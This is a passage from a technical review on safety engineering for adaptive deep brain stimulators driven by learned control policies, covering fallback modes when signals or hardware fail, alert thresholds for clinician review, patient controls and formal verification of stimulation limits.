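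Continued learning can also turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. Suppose interference from the heart keeps measured beta above the threshold for a day, whatever the dose. A frozen policy may respond badly, but it will recover when the signal does. With the Duke reward, a policy that kept learning would drift towards no stimulation and could still deliver too little after the interference ended.

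Freezing the policy also makes the evidence easier to interpret. An off-policy estimate, a bench test or a clinician's examination applies to the version evaluated at the time. If the policy changes overnight, the results may no longer apply to the version the patient is using.

Some designs fall between the two extremes. The Duke group's policies stayed fixed during each session and changed only between visits, after an evaluation. In *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model*, Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018) used two loops: a fast inner loop that responds to beta using a rule with a few adjustable parameters, and a slow outer loop that searches for better values for them. A clinician could set limits on a few parameters far more easily than on the thousands of weights in a neural network. The evidence for this design also comes from simulation.

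For use at home, freezing the policy is the better choice at present. The device can keep recording, and researchers can train a replacement on the new data and evaluate it before a clinician approves the change. Harm from a frozen policy that slowly goes out of date seems easier to catch than harm from one that learns harmful behaviour overnight. This judgement could change if frozen policies proved to lose their benefit within weeks. The Duke study cannot show whether they do, because its policies changed from one monthly visit to the next.

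## What the device does when a limit or signal fails

The device needs a planned response to faults such as a broken wire or a corrupted signal, because freezing the policy does not protect the patient from them. The best response depends on whether the policy has requested a setting outside the envelope, the hardware has delivered a different current from the one requested, or the brain signal is missing or misleading.

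Engineers and regulators wrote most of the advice on these faults, and most of the experience in patients is with rule-based devices. None of the trials described so far compared fallback modes.

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is non-binding guidance for devices that measure the body and adjust treatment automatically, and parts of it apply to implanted stimulators. It advises manufacturers to consider how long a user needs to react before a hazard develops, but it gives no response times in seconds and no specific advice on machine learning. The response times below are therefore estimates for the example patient, not regulatory requirements.

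### A request outside the envelope

A request outside the limits is the easiest failure to detect, because the limiter checks every request before the current changes. An occasional small correction by the limiter does not justify leaving automatic control.

The device should leave automatic control if the controller requests an absurd current, such as 36 mA, or if corrections continue for too long. The FDA recommends telling the user when a device has stayed at its maximum output for longer than expected without achieving the intended result.

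A request can also fail to arrive, for instance when the tablet running a research policy crashes. A timer can detect this and start the fallback mode after, say, three missed decisions, or six seconds. The timer has to run in the implant, because a crashed tablet cannot report its own failure.

### An output that differs from the command

The limiter cannot detect this failure because the request is acceptable, so the implant has to measure what it delivers. Marks and colleagues describe one way to do this by monitoring the current through a reference resistor. If the resistor is 100 ohms, a current of 3.0 mA should produce 0.3 volts across it. A reading of 0.2 volts means that only 2.0 mA is flowing, perhaps because the impedance is now too high for the stimulator to deliver 3.0 mA even at its maximum voltage.

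The device must respond faster to too much current than to too little. At 130 hertz, pulses are less than 8 milliseconds apart, so a device that detects too much current should correct it or stop before the next pulse, which is sooner than any patient could reach a handset. If the current is too low, the device can spend a few seconds repeating the measurement to rule out a brief error.

The device should freeze the policy's dose request during those seconds, until the output is reliable again. Without the freeze, a loose connection could cut the current, beta power could rise, and the policy could raise its request to 3.5 mA. The patient would then suddenly receive the highest approved dose when the connection recovers.

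Returning to a fixed setting doesn't help if the current still has to pass through a broken wire. The device could switch to other contacts the clinician has already tested. Otherwise, it may have to stop stimulation on that side and alert the patient at once.

Software can cause a similar mismatch. Medtronic's *INS Replacement Cycling Notification* (2021) describes an error involving cycling, a setting that turns stimulation on and off at intervals. When clinicians used certain versions of the programming software to copy a patient's settings to a replacement stimulator, cycling could appear enabled when it was disabled. Each pulse could still have the right amplitude, so checking only the current would have missed the error. To catch it, the device would also have to compare how long stimulation was on with the programmed schedule.

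### A missing or corrupted signal

A missing reading is easy to detect when one is due every two seconds, but filling the gap with the wrong value can be dangerous. If the software enters a zero, the input to a policy like Duke's falsely indicates excellent control of beta power. The zero stays in the policy's ten-reading history for the next ten decisions, so one lost reading could distort the dose for 20 seconds. Repeating the last valid reading is safer for a single gap but unreliable after several in a row.

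Corrupted readings are harder to recognise because the true signal is small. In ADAPT-PD, the average peak clinicians found in patients off medication was about 2 microvolts. Wilkins and colleagues list many sources of interference besides the heartbeat. The two recording contacts on either side of the stimulating contact may have different impedances, the lead may break, or fluid may leak into it. Turning the head, standing up or changing the stimulation can also disturb the signal briefly.

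Software can use simple rules to reject some of these readings, such as a value that never changes, a jump too large to be biological, or a rhythm that matches the heartbeat. It can also detect saturation, in which interference pushes the amplifier to its maximum and its output no longer reflects brain activity. Marks and colleagues add that designers should plan for physically impossible measurements, such as a nerve response with a negative size.

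Medtronic's device reduces the effect of brief interference by averaging the signal and waiting before it reacts. Stanslaski and colleagues report that in the trial's single-threshold mode, the signal had to stay past the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds before the device changed stimulation. After each change, the device ignored the signal for 550 milliseconds by default, which kept the change from triggering a false response. These delays cannot filter out interference that lasts all day. The researchers also checked for interference when they set up the device, but a signal that is clean in the clinic can deteriorate later.

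For the example patient, the device can safely take a few seconds to confirm that the signal has failed. The limiter lets the current change by at most 0.1 mA every two seconds, so even a false signal can move it by only 0.3 mA in six seconds. Without the limiter, the device would have to detect a bad signal almost immediately.

### A signal unlike the training data

An accurate signal can still differ from the data used to train the policy, for example after a change of medication. Out-of-distribution detection methods measure this difference. Marks and colleagues recommend such detection for future stimulators that use artificial intelligence, but don't specify a method or report any tests.

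A simple detector could summarise each 20-second sequence by its average beta, m, and the average change between successive readings, c. Suppose that in the training data m averaged 1.0 microvolt with a standard deviation of 0.2, and c averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the two measures are unrelated, the distance of a new sequence from the training data is

√[((m − 1.0) / 0.2)² + ((c − 0.10) / 0.03)²]

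A sequence with an average of 1.1 and an average change of 0.25 has a distance of about 5, which is very unusual. Every reading in it might be normal, so a check on individual values would pass it. The detector flags the sequence because the readings change from one to the next far more than they did in training.

The alarm cutoff is hard to set. In a controller that makes 43,200 decisions a day, a cutoff that flags only 0.1% of ordinary sequences would still cause about 43 false alarms daily. Requiring several flagged sequences in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than might be expected, because each sequence shares nine of its ten readings with the one before.

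The detector for unfamiliar input can also miss misleading readings that look familiar. When a tremor lowers beta power, for example, the detector may pass the sequence because it looks just like successful treatment. The detector is therefore a useful addition to the approved lower limit but cannot replace it.

### Choosing a fallback mode

Holding the last setting avoids a sudden change, so it works well when the signal is lost for a few seconds. It is a poor choice if the loss lasts for hours, because a current that suits the patient before the morning medication may be too strong once the drug takes effect.

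The fault may also have changed the last setting. If interference has been raising the current for ten seconds before the device detects it, holding the last setting preserves the error. Marks and colleagues suggest that designers consider the last known good state instead, which here would be the amplitude from before the interference began. This avoids the error, but that amplitude was still chosen for earlier conditions.

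Returning to the clinician's continuous setting is usually better for a long interruption. The example patient has used 3.0 mA continuously through many cycles of medication, and this setting needs no brain signal. The patient loses only the extra benefit of adaptation. But a patient who started adaptive treatment soon after surgery might have no proven continuous setting to return to.

A low setting, such as the patient's lower limit of 2.0 mA, protects better against overstimulation and makes sense when the patient already has side effects. But the clinician chose that limit while the patient was on medication, so it may be too low overnight or before the first dose of the day.

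Only switching off stimulation rules out harm from the current, so it is the right choice when the device cannot control its output. For a lesser fault, such as a lost signal, whether switching off is acceptable depends on how the disease affects the patient without stimulation.

### Why the disease matters

In Parkinson's disease, symptoms return when stimulation stops, tremor within seconds or minutes and slowness within about an hour. ADAPT-PD scored patients' untreated symptoms only about 15 minutes after stimulation was switched off. These observations come from supervised sessions and don't show the effect of losing stimulation for days, but they are enough to rule out switching stimulation off as a routine response to a bad beta signal.

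Loss of stimulation can also leave the patient unable to correct the problem. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), doctors should not implant Medtronic's system in people who cannot operate the patient control device and have nobody to help them. But someone who can operate it during treatment may struggle once a severe tremor returns. A fallback mode for Parkinson's disease should therefore maintain treatment without waiting for the patient to act.

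NeuroPace's epilepsy device, by contrast, stimulates only in short bursts. Even the 500 seconds a day in the earlier example is only 0.6% of the time. If the device stops, the patient loses protection against the next seizure, but not a current that was suppressing symptoms from minute to minute.

Marks and colleagues report that the device suspends treatment when the battery voltage falls too low, when it finds an internal error it cannot recover from, or when interference from electrical surgery triggers a safety reset. After an internal error or a safety reset, treatment stays off until a clinician reprograms the device or, if necessary, replaces it. This is a reasonable way to handle a serious fault, but a missed seizure can injure someone, so the patient needs to know that the device has stopped.

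In spinal cord stimulation for pain, the device may revert to a fixed current when noise spoils the measured nerve response. Because posture affects how strong that current feels, a fairly low setting seems preferable. The patient may have more pain until the signal recovers, but is less likely to receive an unpleasant jolt.

### Leaving and resuming automatic control

Marks and colleagues use the term *exit criteria* for the conditions that end automatic control. The device should leave automatic control as soon as there is real doubt about whether the stimulation is appropriate, even without proof of a fault. Periodic "trust checks" test for known faults and for signs that the system is operating outside its assumptions. A failed check should produce an alert and usually start the fallback mode. A clinician can also start the fallback mode, for instance before a scan.

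*Entrance criteria* are the conditions for starting or resuming automatic control. After a fault, the fault must have cleared, and the designer must decide how long the checks must pass and which target the controller should use when it restarts. The FDA defines the terms slightly differently: entrance criteria are the information the device needs before automatic control begins, and exit criteria are the information it gives the user when automatic control ends. A good design needs both the conditions and the information. The FDA recommends telling the user why the mode changed, what the device is doing now, and how to intervene.

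A device that resumed automatic control as soon as the signal looked normal could switch modes repeatedly. If a loose connection alternated between ten seconds of good signal and ten seconds of bad signal, a device that left automatic control within six seconds of the signal going bad and resumed at the next good reading would switch to the fallback mode and back 180 times an hour. If it required a full minute of good signal before resuming, it would stay in the fallback mode.

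A stricter threshold for resuming automatic control prevents the device from switching repeatedly when interference hovers around the limit. For example, a device that leaves automatic control when interference affects more than 20% of the signal might resume only when interference falls below 5%. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

The current should change gradually in both directions. A change of 0.6 mA would take less than a tenth of a second at the fastest rates that Wilkins and colleagues describe, about 8 mA per second. In their tests on nine patients, those with a replacement stimulator rarely tolerated fast changes, while those with their first device usually coped better. Some patients tolerated no ramping at all, so a clinician should test the change to the fallback setting before relying on it.

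Ramping can disturb the brain signal, so the device should finish the ramp before it starts counting good readings. Otherwise, it may register interference from the ramp as a continuing fault.

A device can sometimes avoid its fallback mode by switching to a backup signal. In Medtronic's dual-threshold mode, a signal from one side of the brain can control stimulation on both. If the left signal failed, the device could use the right one instead, provided the clinician had approved the switch in advance. A learned policy would need separate evaluation with the second signal, because beta power may behave differently on each side.

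### A lost signal, second by second

The example patient is receiving 2.4 mA when a loose connection interrupts the signal from one recording contact, but the stimulating contact still works. The device is set to leave automatic control and return to 3.0 mA after three invalid readings in a row, then resume automatic control after 30 valid ones in a row. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a trial.

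| Time | What happens | Current |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The device records its last valid reading | 2.4 mA |
| 1 s | The connection fails | 2.4 mA |
| 2 s | First invalid reading; the device holds the current | 2.4 mA |
| 4 s | Second invalid reading; the device still holds | 2.4 mA |
| 6 s | Third invalid reading; the device locks out the policy, logs the reason, alerts the patient and starts to ramp | 2.5 mA |
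| 8–16 s | The current rises by 0.1 mA every two seconds | 2.6–3.0 mA |
| 40 s | The signal returns and the device starts counting valid readings | 3.0 mA |
| 70 s | The patient stands up, which spoils one reading and resets the count | 3.0 mA |
| 72 s | The count starts again | 3.0 mA |
| 130 s | Thirtieth valid reading; the policy resumes and requests 2.5 mA | 2.9 mA |
| 132–138 s | The current falls by 0.1 mA every two seconds | 2.8–2.5 mA |

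The patient's stimulation reaches the continuous setting 15 seconds after the connection fails. Without the signal check, the lost signal might have reached the policy as a beta reading of zero. The policy could then have lowered the current to 2.0 mA by the eighth second and kept it there. The limiter would have allowed every step, because 2.0 mA is an approved amplitude.

The one-minute wait also clears the bad readings from the policy's 20-second history. But a loose connection will probably fail again, so after several interruptions in a day, the device should stay at 3.0 mA until a clinician has examined it, even if the signal looks normal.

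### Medtronic's adaptive mode and the patient's controls

Pausing adaptation on Medtronic's device returns stimulation to the fixed level set by the clinician. The FDA summary distinguishes this from switching stimulation off. Stanslaski and colleagues told ADAPT-PD participants to pause adaptation whenever they felt it wasn't working well, and then to contact their clinician.

Both accounts concern a pause that the patient starts. The FDA summary's description of the adaptive feature does not include an automatic response to a lost signal. Marks and colleagues, some of whom work for Medtronic, write that an adaptive system for Parkinson's disease may default to continuous stimulation when interference disrupts its signal. They describe such systems in general, so this doesn't establish how Medtronic's device behaves.

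A clinician should check the programming guide for the patient's stimulator model before assuming that the device will return to the fixed level by itself. It is also prudent to choose upper and lower limits that the patient can tolerate for several hours, in case a bad signal holds the current at one of them.

The patient needs separate controls for pausing adaptation, lowering the amplitude and stopping stimulation. Pausing adaptation is right when the dose keeps changing for no apparent reason. Lowering the amplitude may relieve a side effect without bringing back all the symptoms. A full stop is for stimulation that has become intolerable. Marks and colleagues list all three kinds of control for Parkinson's disease.

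After a patient pauses adaptation, the device should not resume it automatically, even if every signal check passes. The patient may have noticed a problem that the device cannot measure. With NeuroPace's device, holding a magnet near the implant suspends treatment, and removing the magnet lets treatment resume. This method suits a brief interruption, but someone with Parkinson's disease may need the pause to last until the next appointment.

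The stop control also has to work when other parts of the system fail. If a research patient's only stop button is on the tablet that runs the policy, one crash could disable both. A separate handset or a magnet would still let the patient stop the stimulation.

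## Deciding when a clinician must review

A patient can get worse even when each setting is within the approved range, the delivered current matches the command and the signal looks normal. Neither the limiter nor the fallback mode activates in this case, so a clinician has to recognise the decline. Without a planned review trigger, that may not happen until the next appointment.

The evidence below comes from rule-based brain stimulators and from heart implants such as pacemakers and defibrillators, not from learned policies. Clinics that monitor heart implants already receive alerts from patients' homes.

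### A stimulator stuck at its minimum

A patient advocate with Parkinson's disease described this kind of failure in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (September 2026). For several weeks, his adaptive stimulator had often dropped to the lowest amplitude his clinic had approved. That amplitude suited him during sleep, but he needed more current during the day. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech more, froze more often while walking and fell a few times.

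He blames the control rule, which lowers the current when the device doesn't detect a strong enough beta signal. He could not adjust the range himself, so even a small change required a clinic appointment. He eventually went back to continuous stimulation, which was easy to do on his device.

In a note accompanying the account, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano, who co-wrote the paper on ADAPT-PD's methods, replies that adaptive stimulation can do more than detect beta and that clinicians are learning new techniques daily. Fasano answers the advocate's complaint that the field relies too heavily on beta, but not the advocate's complaint about patient control.

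This is one person's report about a rule-based device, and it includes no recordings or settings. A change in his disease or medication might explain part of the decline. But the pattern he describes is common soon after programming. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, the study of eight patients on Medtronic's commercial system, reports that stimulation was stuck at the upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres at the first follow-up visit. Clinicians had based one patient's signal thresholds on a short recording in the clinic. These were too high for daily life, so the current stayed at the minimum while the patient still had symptoms.

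The first Newronika patient described earlier did well despite regular periods at both limits, so time at a limit is not always a bad sign. A useful trigger has to distinguish a patient's normal pattern from a harmful one.

### Events that should prompt a review

The response times in this table are proposals for someone like the example patient, not published standards.

| Trigger | Data behind it | Suggested response | Available now? |
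|---|---|---|---|
| Long time at a limit | Share of waking time at the minimum and maximum | Within a week; next working day if symptoms are worse | Medtronic's device stores the data; an automatic alert would be new |
| Frequent corrections by the limiter | Requested and delivered settings, with reasons | Within a week | New function |
| Entry into fallback mode | Time, cause and duration | Next working day; same day if treatment has stopped | Depends on the device; a learned policy needs its own log |
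| Impedance change | Impedance of each contact; measured current | Same day if the current is wrong; otherwise within a week | Implants monitor impedance; an alert from home may be new |
| Loss of signal or connection | Share of invalid readings; date of last upload | Within three days | Partly; regular uploads would be new for some devices |
| Fall or worse symptoms | Patient's report, marked events, wearable sensor | Same day after a fall; otherwise next working day | Patients can mark events; automatic fall alerts would be new |
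| Medication change | Prescription record or patient's report | Before the change if possible; otherwise within a week | Needs information from outside the implant |
| Policy update | Version, date and limits in force | Before home use and again after a week | New function |

Medtronic's device already stores much of the data for the time-at-limit trigger. According to Stanslaski and colleagues, it keeps ten-minute averages of the brain signal for up to 60 days and shows the clinician how much of each day the signal spent above, between and below the thresholds. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians used these records when adjusting the settings.

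The alert should use the recorded current, not the time the signal spent below the lower threshold. In the dual-threshold mode, the current can stay at the minimum for hours while the signal is between the two thresholds and appears to be in its target range.

Patients can also mark up to four kinds of event, such as a period of involuntary movement, and the device then records 30 seconds of brain activity. Medtronic acknowledges that falls and freezing are hard to capture this way, because patients mark these events only after they happen. The mark still gives the clinician a date and time, which may be more useful than the recording.

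NeuroPace's epilepsy system provides more support for remote review. Marks and colleagues report that the implant stores 28 days of hourly event counts, one or two days of detailed event records and up to 53 minutes of brain recordings. The patient uses a home monitor to transfer these to an online database, which the clinician can open at any time. Marks and colleagues suggest that software could search such a database for signs of hazards and warn the clinic.

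These devices have no equivalent of the limiter-correction trigger, because a threshold rule confined to its range never requests a setting outside it. A device with a learned policy would need to log requested and delivered settings, as proposed earlier, along with the mode switches, automatic adjustments, clinician interventions and user inputs that the FDA advises manufacturers to record.

### Working out one alert threshold

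Suppose the example patient's stimulator is at its 2.0 mA minimum for an average of 30% of waking time, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points from day to day. The clinic sets the alert three standard deviations above the average:

30 + 3 × 8 = 54%

If the daily values follow a normal distribution, a stable patient exceeds 54% by chance on about 0.135% of days, or once every two years. Across 300 similar patients, the number of chance alerts is

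0.00135 × 365 × 300 ≈ 148 a year

That is about three a week, which a clinic could probably handle. But the calculation describes real patients poorly.

Neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, since poor sleep or an infection can last a week. In the study of eight patients, beta power drifted over several days in 3 of 16 hemispheres, which made the thresholds harder to set. This correlation between days makes flagged days cluster but doesn't change their long-run average of 148.

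Because flagged days cluster, waiting for two in a row prevents fewer chance alerts than it would if days were independent. With independent days, such a pair would occur by chance about once in five years across all 300 patients. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.8, a flagged day has about a 28% chance of being followed by another, and the clinic would see about 41 such pairs a year.

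Correlation also makes a short baseline unreliable. At a correlation of 0.8, two weeks of records give about as precise an estimate of the patient's average as two independent days would. The clinic could easily estimate the average as 25% instead of 30% and set the alert at 49%. This patient would then exceed the alert level on 0.9% of days, more than six times as often as intended.

Skewed data can trigger even more alerts. Suppose the software counts 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. as waking time, but one day in 20 the patient is ill and dozes for much of the day. Beta falls during sleep, so the device spends an average of 58.5% of those days at its minimum, compared with 28.5% of ordinary days. If both kinds of day have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the overall average is still 30% and the standard deviation is still 8 points, but the alert fires on about 4% of days, or nearly 4,600 times a year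 across 300 patients.

The clinic could instead set the alert at the highest value in the patient's last 60 days. Even if nothing has changed, each new day has a 1 in 61 chance of exceeding that value, so the clinic would get about 1,800 alerts a year. It would be better to test a proposed threshold on several months of stored data before switching it on. NeuroPace's platform already lets clinicians simulate new seizure-detection settings this way.

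A personal baseline also fails if the programming was wrong from the first day, because the baseline will include the error. A patient who has always spent 90% of the day at the minimum will never trigger an alert. The clinic therefore needs an early visit and a fixed ceiling on that time, perhaps 70% of the day, for every patient.

### Missed decline and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when staff see so many unimportant alerts that they start to ignore them or respond slowly. Raising the threshold reduces alerts but delays detection of real decline. Suppose the example patient's condition changes and the average time at the minimum rises from 30% to 46%. The table assumes that daily values are normally distributed and independent.

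| Alert above | Chance alerts a year in 300 stable patients | Days flagged after the change | Chance of a full week with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2,490 | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 680 | 31% | 8% |
| 54% | 148 | 16% | 30% |

If staff spend 15 minutes on each alert, those triggered by chance would take more than 600 hours a year at the lowest threshold and 37 hours at the highest. But at the highest threshold, the patient might go another week without enough stimulation and fall in that time.

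Combining symptom reports with the device's data can improve the trade-off. If stable patients report bad symptoms on 5% of days, regardless of how long the device spends at its minimum, requiring both a bad report and a value above 46% leaves about 125 chance alerts a year. But reports are hard to collect. In the study of eight patients, participants completed only about half of their home questionnaires during adaptive stimulation. The software should not treat a missing answer as a sign that the patient is well, since a patient who has become much worse may be less able to answer.

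Heart clinics have more experience with this problem. *Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program* cites a group of 26,713 patients whose implants sent 82,797 alerts in a year, an average of about three per patient. About 45% of the patients had no alerts.

*Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Helsinki hospital reduced its alerts. In 2023 the clinic monitored 3,732 heart implants and received 2,306 alerts, of which staff judged 57% clinically irrelevant. Staff switched off irrelevant alerts patient by patient, such as an alert for a known irregular rhythm in someone already taking medication to prevent clots. Over the year, the alert rate fell 44%, from 0.07 to 0.04 per device per month.

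The share of alerts that led to a clinic visit or emergency care did not change, and the researchers linked none of the 173 deaths among monitored patients to the new alert settings. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the study covered one hospital for one year and had no comparison group. Sane and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee long-term safety.

The most useful lesson seems to be to adjust alerts for individual patients. In Helsinki, 2% of patients produced 30% of the alerts, so raising the threshold for everyone would have reduced protection for many people who were creating little work for the clinic. The 148 chance alerts in the worked example come to 0.04 per patient per month, so a single trigger would produce false alarms at the same rate as the Helsinki clinic's total alerts at the end of the year.

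The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* recommends heart-device alerts for at least battery status, lead integrity and abnormal heart rhythms. The first two carry over directly to brain stimulators because they matter for any implant. The third has no close equivalent in Parkinson's disease. A heart device can record the abnormal rhythm itself, while beta power explains only about 17 to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients, according to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. The review adds that this figure does not measure how closely beta follows one patient's symptoms over time.

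*Patient-initiated transmissions in remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices* cites evidence of better survival with remote monitoring in patients with high-energy devices. Those devices treat dangerous heart rhythms, so the result gives little indication of how much alerts would help someone with Parkinson's disease.

### Who receives the alert

An alert needs a named recipient and a deadline. In Helsinki, nurses check for alerts every morning and assess each one the same working day. They assess patient-initiated transmissions the next working day and routine annual transmissions within two weeks. The nurses handled about half of the alerts and consulted a heart-rhythm specialist on a quarter of those.

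This work takes a dedicated staff of three and a half nurses and half of a specialist's working day for the whole clinic. *Remote Monitoring* describes a smaller Italian clinic with three nurses and a doctor available for two hours every afternoon. Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, warns that such work is often unstructured and short of resources.

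A similar arrangement could suit a brain stimulator with a learned controller. A nurse trained in stimulator programming would read the alerts each working day and refer possible treatment changes to the neurologist. An engineer would also need to be available, because few clinicians could explain why a neural network had started outputting commands for 4 mA. If nobody acknowledged an alert by its deadline, the system would send it to a second person.

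The plan has to include what the device does between an alert and its review, because clinics close at weekends. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 62 hours, until 8 a.m. on Monday. If the only problem is an unusual amount of time at the minimum and the patient feels well, the policy can keep running. If the patient also feels worse, continuous stimulation at 3.0 mA is safer until the review, and the patient should be able to switch to it without waiting for permission. The alert should therefore also go to the patient, with instructions in plain language.

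The connection can also fail, and the clinic then cannot tell a disconnected device from a healthy one. The Helsinki clinic is alerted only after three weeks without a transmission. That seems too long when a patient has just gone home with a learned policy, so the proposed limit in the table of triggers is three days.

### What the review must decide

The clinician has to find the cause before changing anything. A sensible order is:

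1. Ask the patient about symptoms, falls, sleep, illness and medication since the last review.
2. Check the impedance and look for interference in the brain signal, both at rest and while the patient walks.
3. Compare the times of the symptoms with the recorded current and beta power.
4. Hold the current at the setting in question and examine the patient, allowing up to an hour for slowness to return.

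The third step is to distinguish two faults that look alike to the patient. In the study of eight patients, clinicians changed the signal thresholds when the current was stuck at a limit, and the amplitude limits when the current was adapting properly but symptoms persisted. One patient's tremor returned at the lower limit shortly before the next dose of medication, so the clinicians raised that limit from 2.2 to 2.4 mA.

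After the examination, the clinician has four options. The first is to continue treatment unchanged, which is reasonable if the patient is well and the alert has a harmless explanation, such as a week in bed with flu. The clinician should record the reason and set a date to check again. In Helsinki, staff rechecked unclear alerts within one to three months, and the same specialist assessed the alert both times.

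Changing the range is the fastest remedy if the policy spends too long at a dose that doesn't control the symptoms. Raising the example patient's minimum from 2.0 to 2.4 mA takes effect at once. However, the policy still tends to select low doses, so the device may spend just as long at the new minimum. If the device uses scaling, the higher minimum also raises every other dose below the maximum.

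A learned policy may need retraining where a rule-based device would need only a new threshold. The Duke reward contains a beta threshold, but changing it has no effect on an already trained policy. Retraining makes sense if the signal is sound and the policy repeatedly chooses doses that the examination shows to be wrong. If interference is causing the wrong doses, the new policy would learn from the same bad data. The patient can use continuous stimulation while the problem is being fixed.

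The last option is to stop adapting, as two of the eight patients in the study did. One had started with only minor complaints and found the extra visits too much trouble, and the other still had difficulty walking. The patients made almost eight programming visits on average, and as many as 13, before reaching satisfactory settings or giving up. For someone who does well on continuous stimulation, that many visits may be more effort than adaptation is worth.

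### Automation bias and complacency

A review can fail if the clinician trusts the device too much. Automation bias is the tendency to believe an automated system's information without checking it. Complacency means monitoring the system less often or less carefully because it seems unlikely to be wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider both, along with the loss of skill that can follow when a machine makes most of the decisions.

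When a policy keeps beta power below its threshold, the chart looks excellent even if the patient is falling. A clinician who opens the chart first may trust it and attribute the falls to the disease rather than to too little stimulation. Asking about symptoms before looking at the data is an easy precaution, although none of these studies tested it.

Automatic control can also hide a gradual decline. The FDA warns that a device may keep a measured variable steady by changing the treatment, so the usual alarm never sounds. Suppose the example patient's policy raises the average current from 2.6 to 3.3 mA over six months to keep beta steady. The beta chart would stay flat, and only the record of the current would show that the patient now needs much more stimulation. The clinician should see the two charts side by side, and a sustained rise in dose could itself trigger a review.

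Alerts cannot replace regular reviews. In Helsinki, staff acted on 11% of the 3,335 routine transmissions, even though the same devices could also send alerts. In ADAPT-PD, patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation had four scheduled visits over about ten months. A newly trained policy probably needs closer attention, such as checks after a week and after a month.

Clinicians can also use these visits to update the patient's continuous setting. If nobody has tested it for two years, it may no longer suit the patient when the clinician needs to stop the policy.

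### How much the patient may adjust

The patient advocate in Tomorrow Edition argues that patients should be able to make small changes to the range themselves, because requiring a specialist for every adjustment burdens both the patient and the clinic.

Distance makes clinic visits more burdensome. In *Travel distance may have a negative impact on the outcome*, patients who lived far from their clinic kept a meaningful long-term reduction in involuntary movements only if they attended regularly. The groups also differed in their medication, so missed visits may not fully explain the result. Video appointments could reduce the need to travel. In *Influence of Online Sessions via a Deep Brain Stimulation Device* (2026), 16 patients saved an average of 280 minutes per visit and their movement did not worsen, although their sleep deteriorated modestly. The study had no separate control group.

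The clinic also has good reasons to keep some control. Manual changes make the recordings harder to interpret, and *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* recommends that patients avoid them while clinicians collect data for programming. Patients' preferences can also differ from what their symptom diaries show. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that about 45% of ADAPT-PD patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had fewer hours of good symptom control on it. They may have valued something the diaries didn't capture, such as steadier days.

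More patient involvement would create more work for the clinic. Patients with heart implants send up to 22% of all transmissions themselves, and most of these need no action. But reports from people with Parkinson's disease may be more useful to the clinician than those from heart patients, because a brain stimulator cannot measure how well the patient is walking or speaking, while a heart implant can measure much of what its clinic needs to know.

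A reasonable compromise is to let patients raise the lower limit but not the upper one. The example patient could raise the lower limit from 2.0 to 2.4 mA in steps of 0.1 mA, while the upper limit stayed at 3.5 mA. Every dose would remain within the range the clinician had approved, and a patient whose stimulation was stuck too low could correct it the same day. If the higher limit caused side effects, the patient could lower it again, but not below 2.0 mA. The device would log each change, and two increases in a week would trigger a review.

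## Testing the limits before use

Before a patient goes home with a learned policy, its developers have to support two claims: that the device never delivers a setting outside the operating envelope, and that the policy treats the patient well inside it. The limiter keeps the device inside the envelope, and it is small enough for engineers to prove correct or test in every case. How well the policy treats the patient depends on the patient's brain, so developers can only estimate it from samples.

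Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. If the example patient's policy held the current at 2.0 mA for a week, the device would stay within the envelope while the patient moved badly. A hundred successful sessions wouldn't prove that the limiter works, because the policy might never have requested a forbidden setting.

The published proofs in this section are for pacemakers, and most use simulated hearts. The evidence on learned policies in people still comes from the four patients in the Duke trial.

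### From a hazard to a requirement

The work starts with a list of what could hurt the patient. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, asks manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. It leaves the manufacturer to decide, and justify, how much risk is acceptable. For the example patient, one line of the analysis might develop like this:

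1. **Hazard:** too much current causes involuntary movements.
2. **Cause:** interference raises the measured beta, and the policy requests 4.1 mA.
3. **Control:** the limiter caps the amplitude at 3.5 mA.
4. **Written requirement:** during automatic control, no pulse exceeds the approved upper limit.
5. **Requirement in logic:** A[] (automatic → amplitude ≤ U).

The symbol A[] means "at every moment, in every possible sequence of events", and U is the upper limit. Mistakes can occur when the written requirement is translated into logic. For example, the written sentence doesn't cover fallback mode or specify how soon a new limit takes effect.

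*Show, Don't Tell* (2024) cites this difficulty in pacemaker research and proposes avoiding it by having software learn the pacemaker's logic from expert demonstrations. That seems a poor choice for a stimulator's hard limits, because a limit such as "never above 3.5 mA" is short enough to write by hand, and a learned requirement would itself need checking.

### Checking every sequence of events

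A model checker is software that explores every state a model of the device can reach. It either confirms that the model meets a requirement or returns a sequence of events that violates it. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues used one on a pacemaker that senses and paces both an upper and a lower chamber of the heart.

In one study, researchers connected a pacemaker model to a simulated heart that could beat at any moment, so the proof covered every pattern of beats instead of a sample. The basic pacemaker design met two requirements that resemble the limits on a stimulator: it kept the gap between beats of the lower chamber to 1,000 milliseconds or less, and it never paced that chamber within 400 milliseconds of the last beat.

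The researchers then added a standard feature that stops the pacemaker from following an abnormally fast rhythm in the heart's upper chamber. The pacemaker switches to a simpler mode until the fast rhythm ends. With this feature, the limit on the gap between heartbeats no longer held. If the pacemaker returned to normal mode at the wrong moment, the next pulse could be up to 150 milliseconds late, which would lower the heart rate from 60 to about 52 beats a minute.

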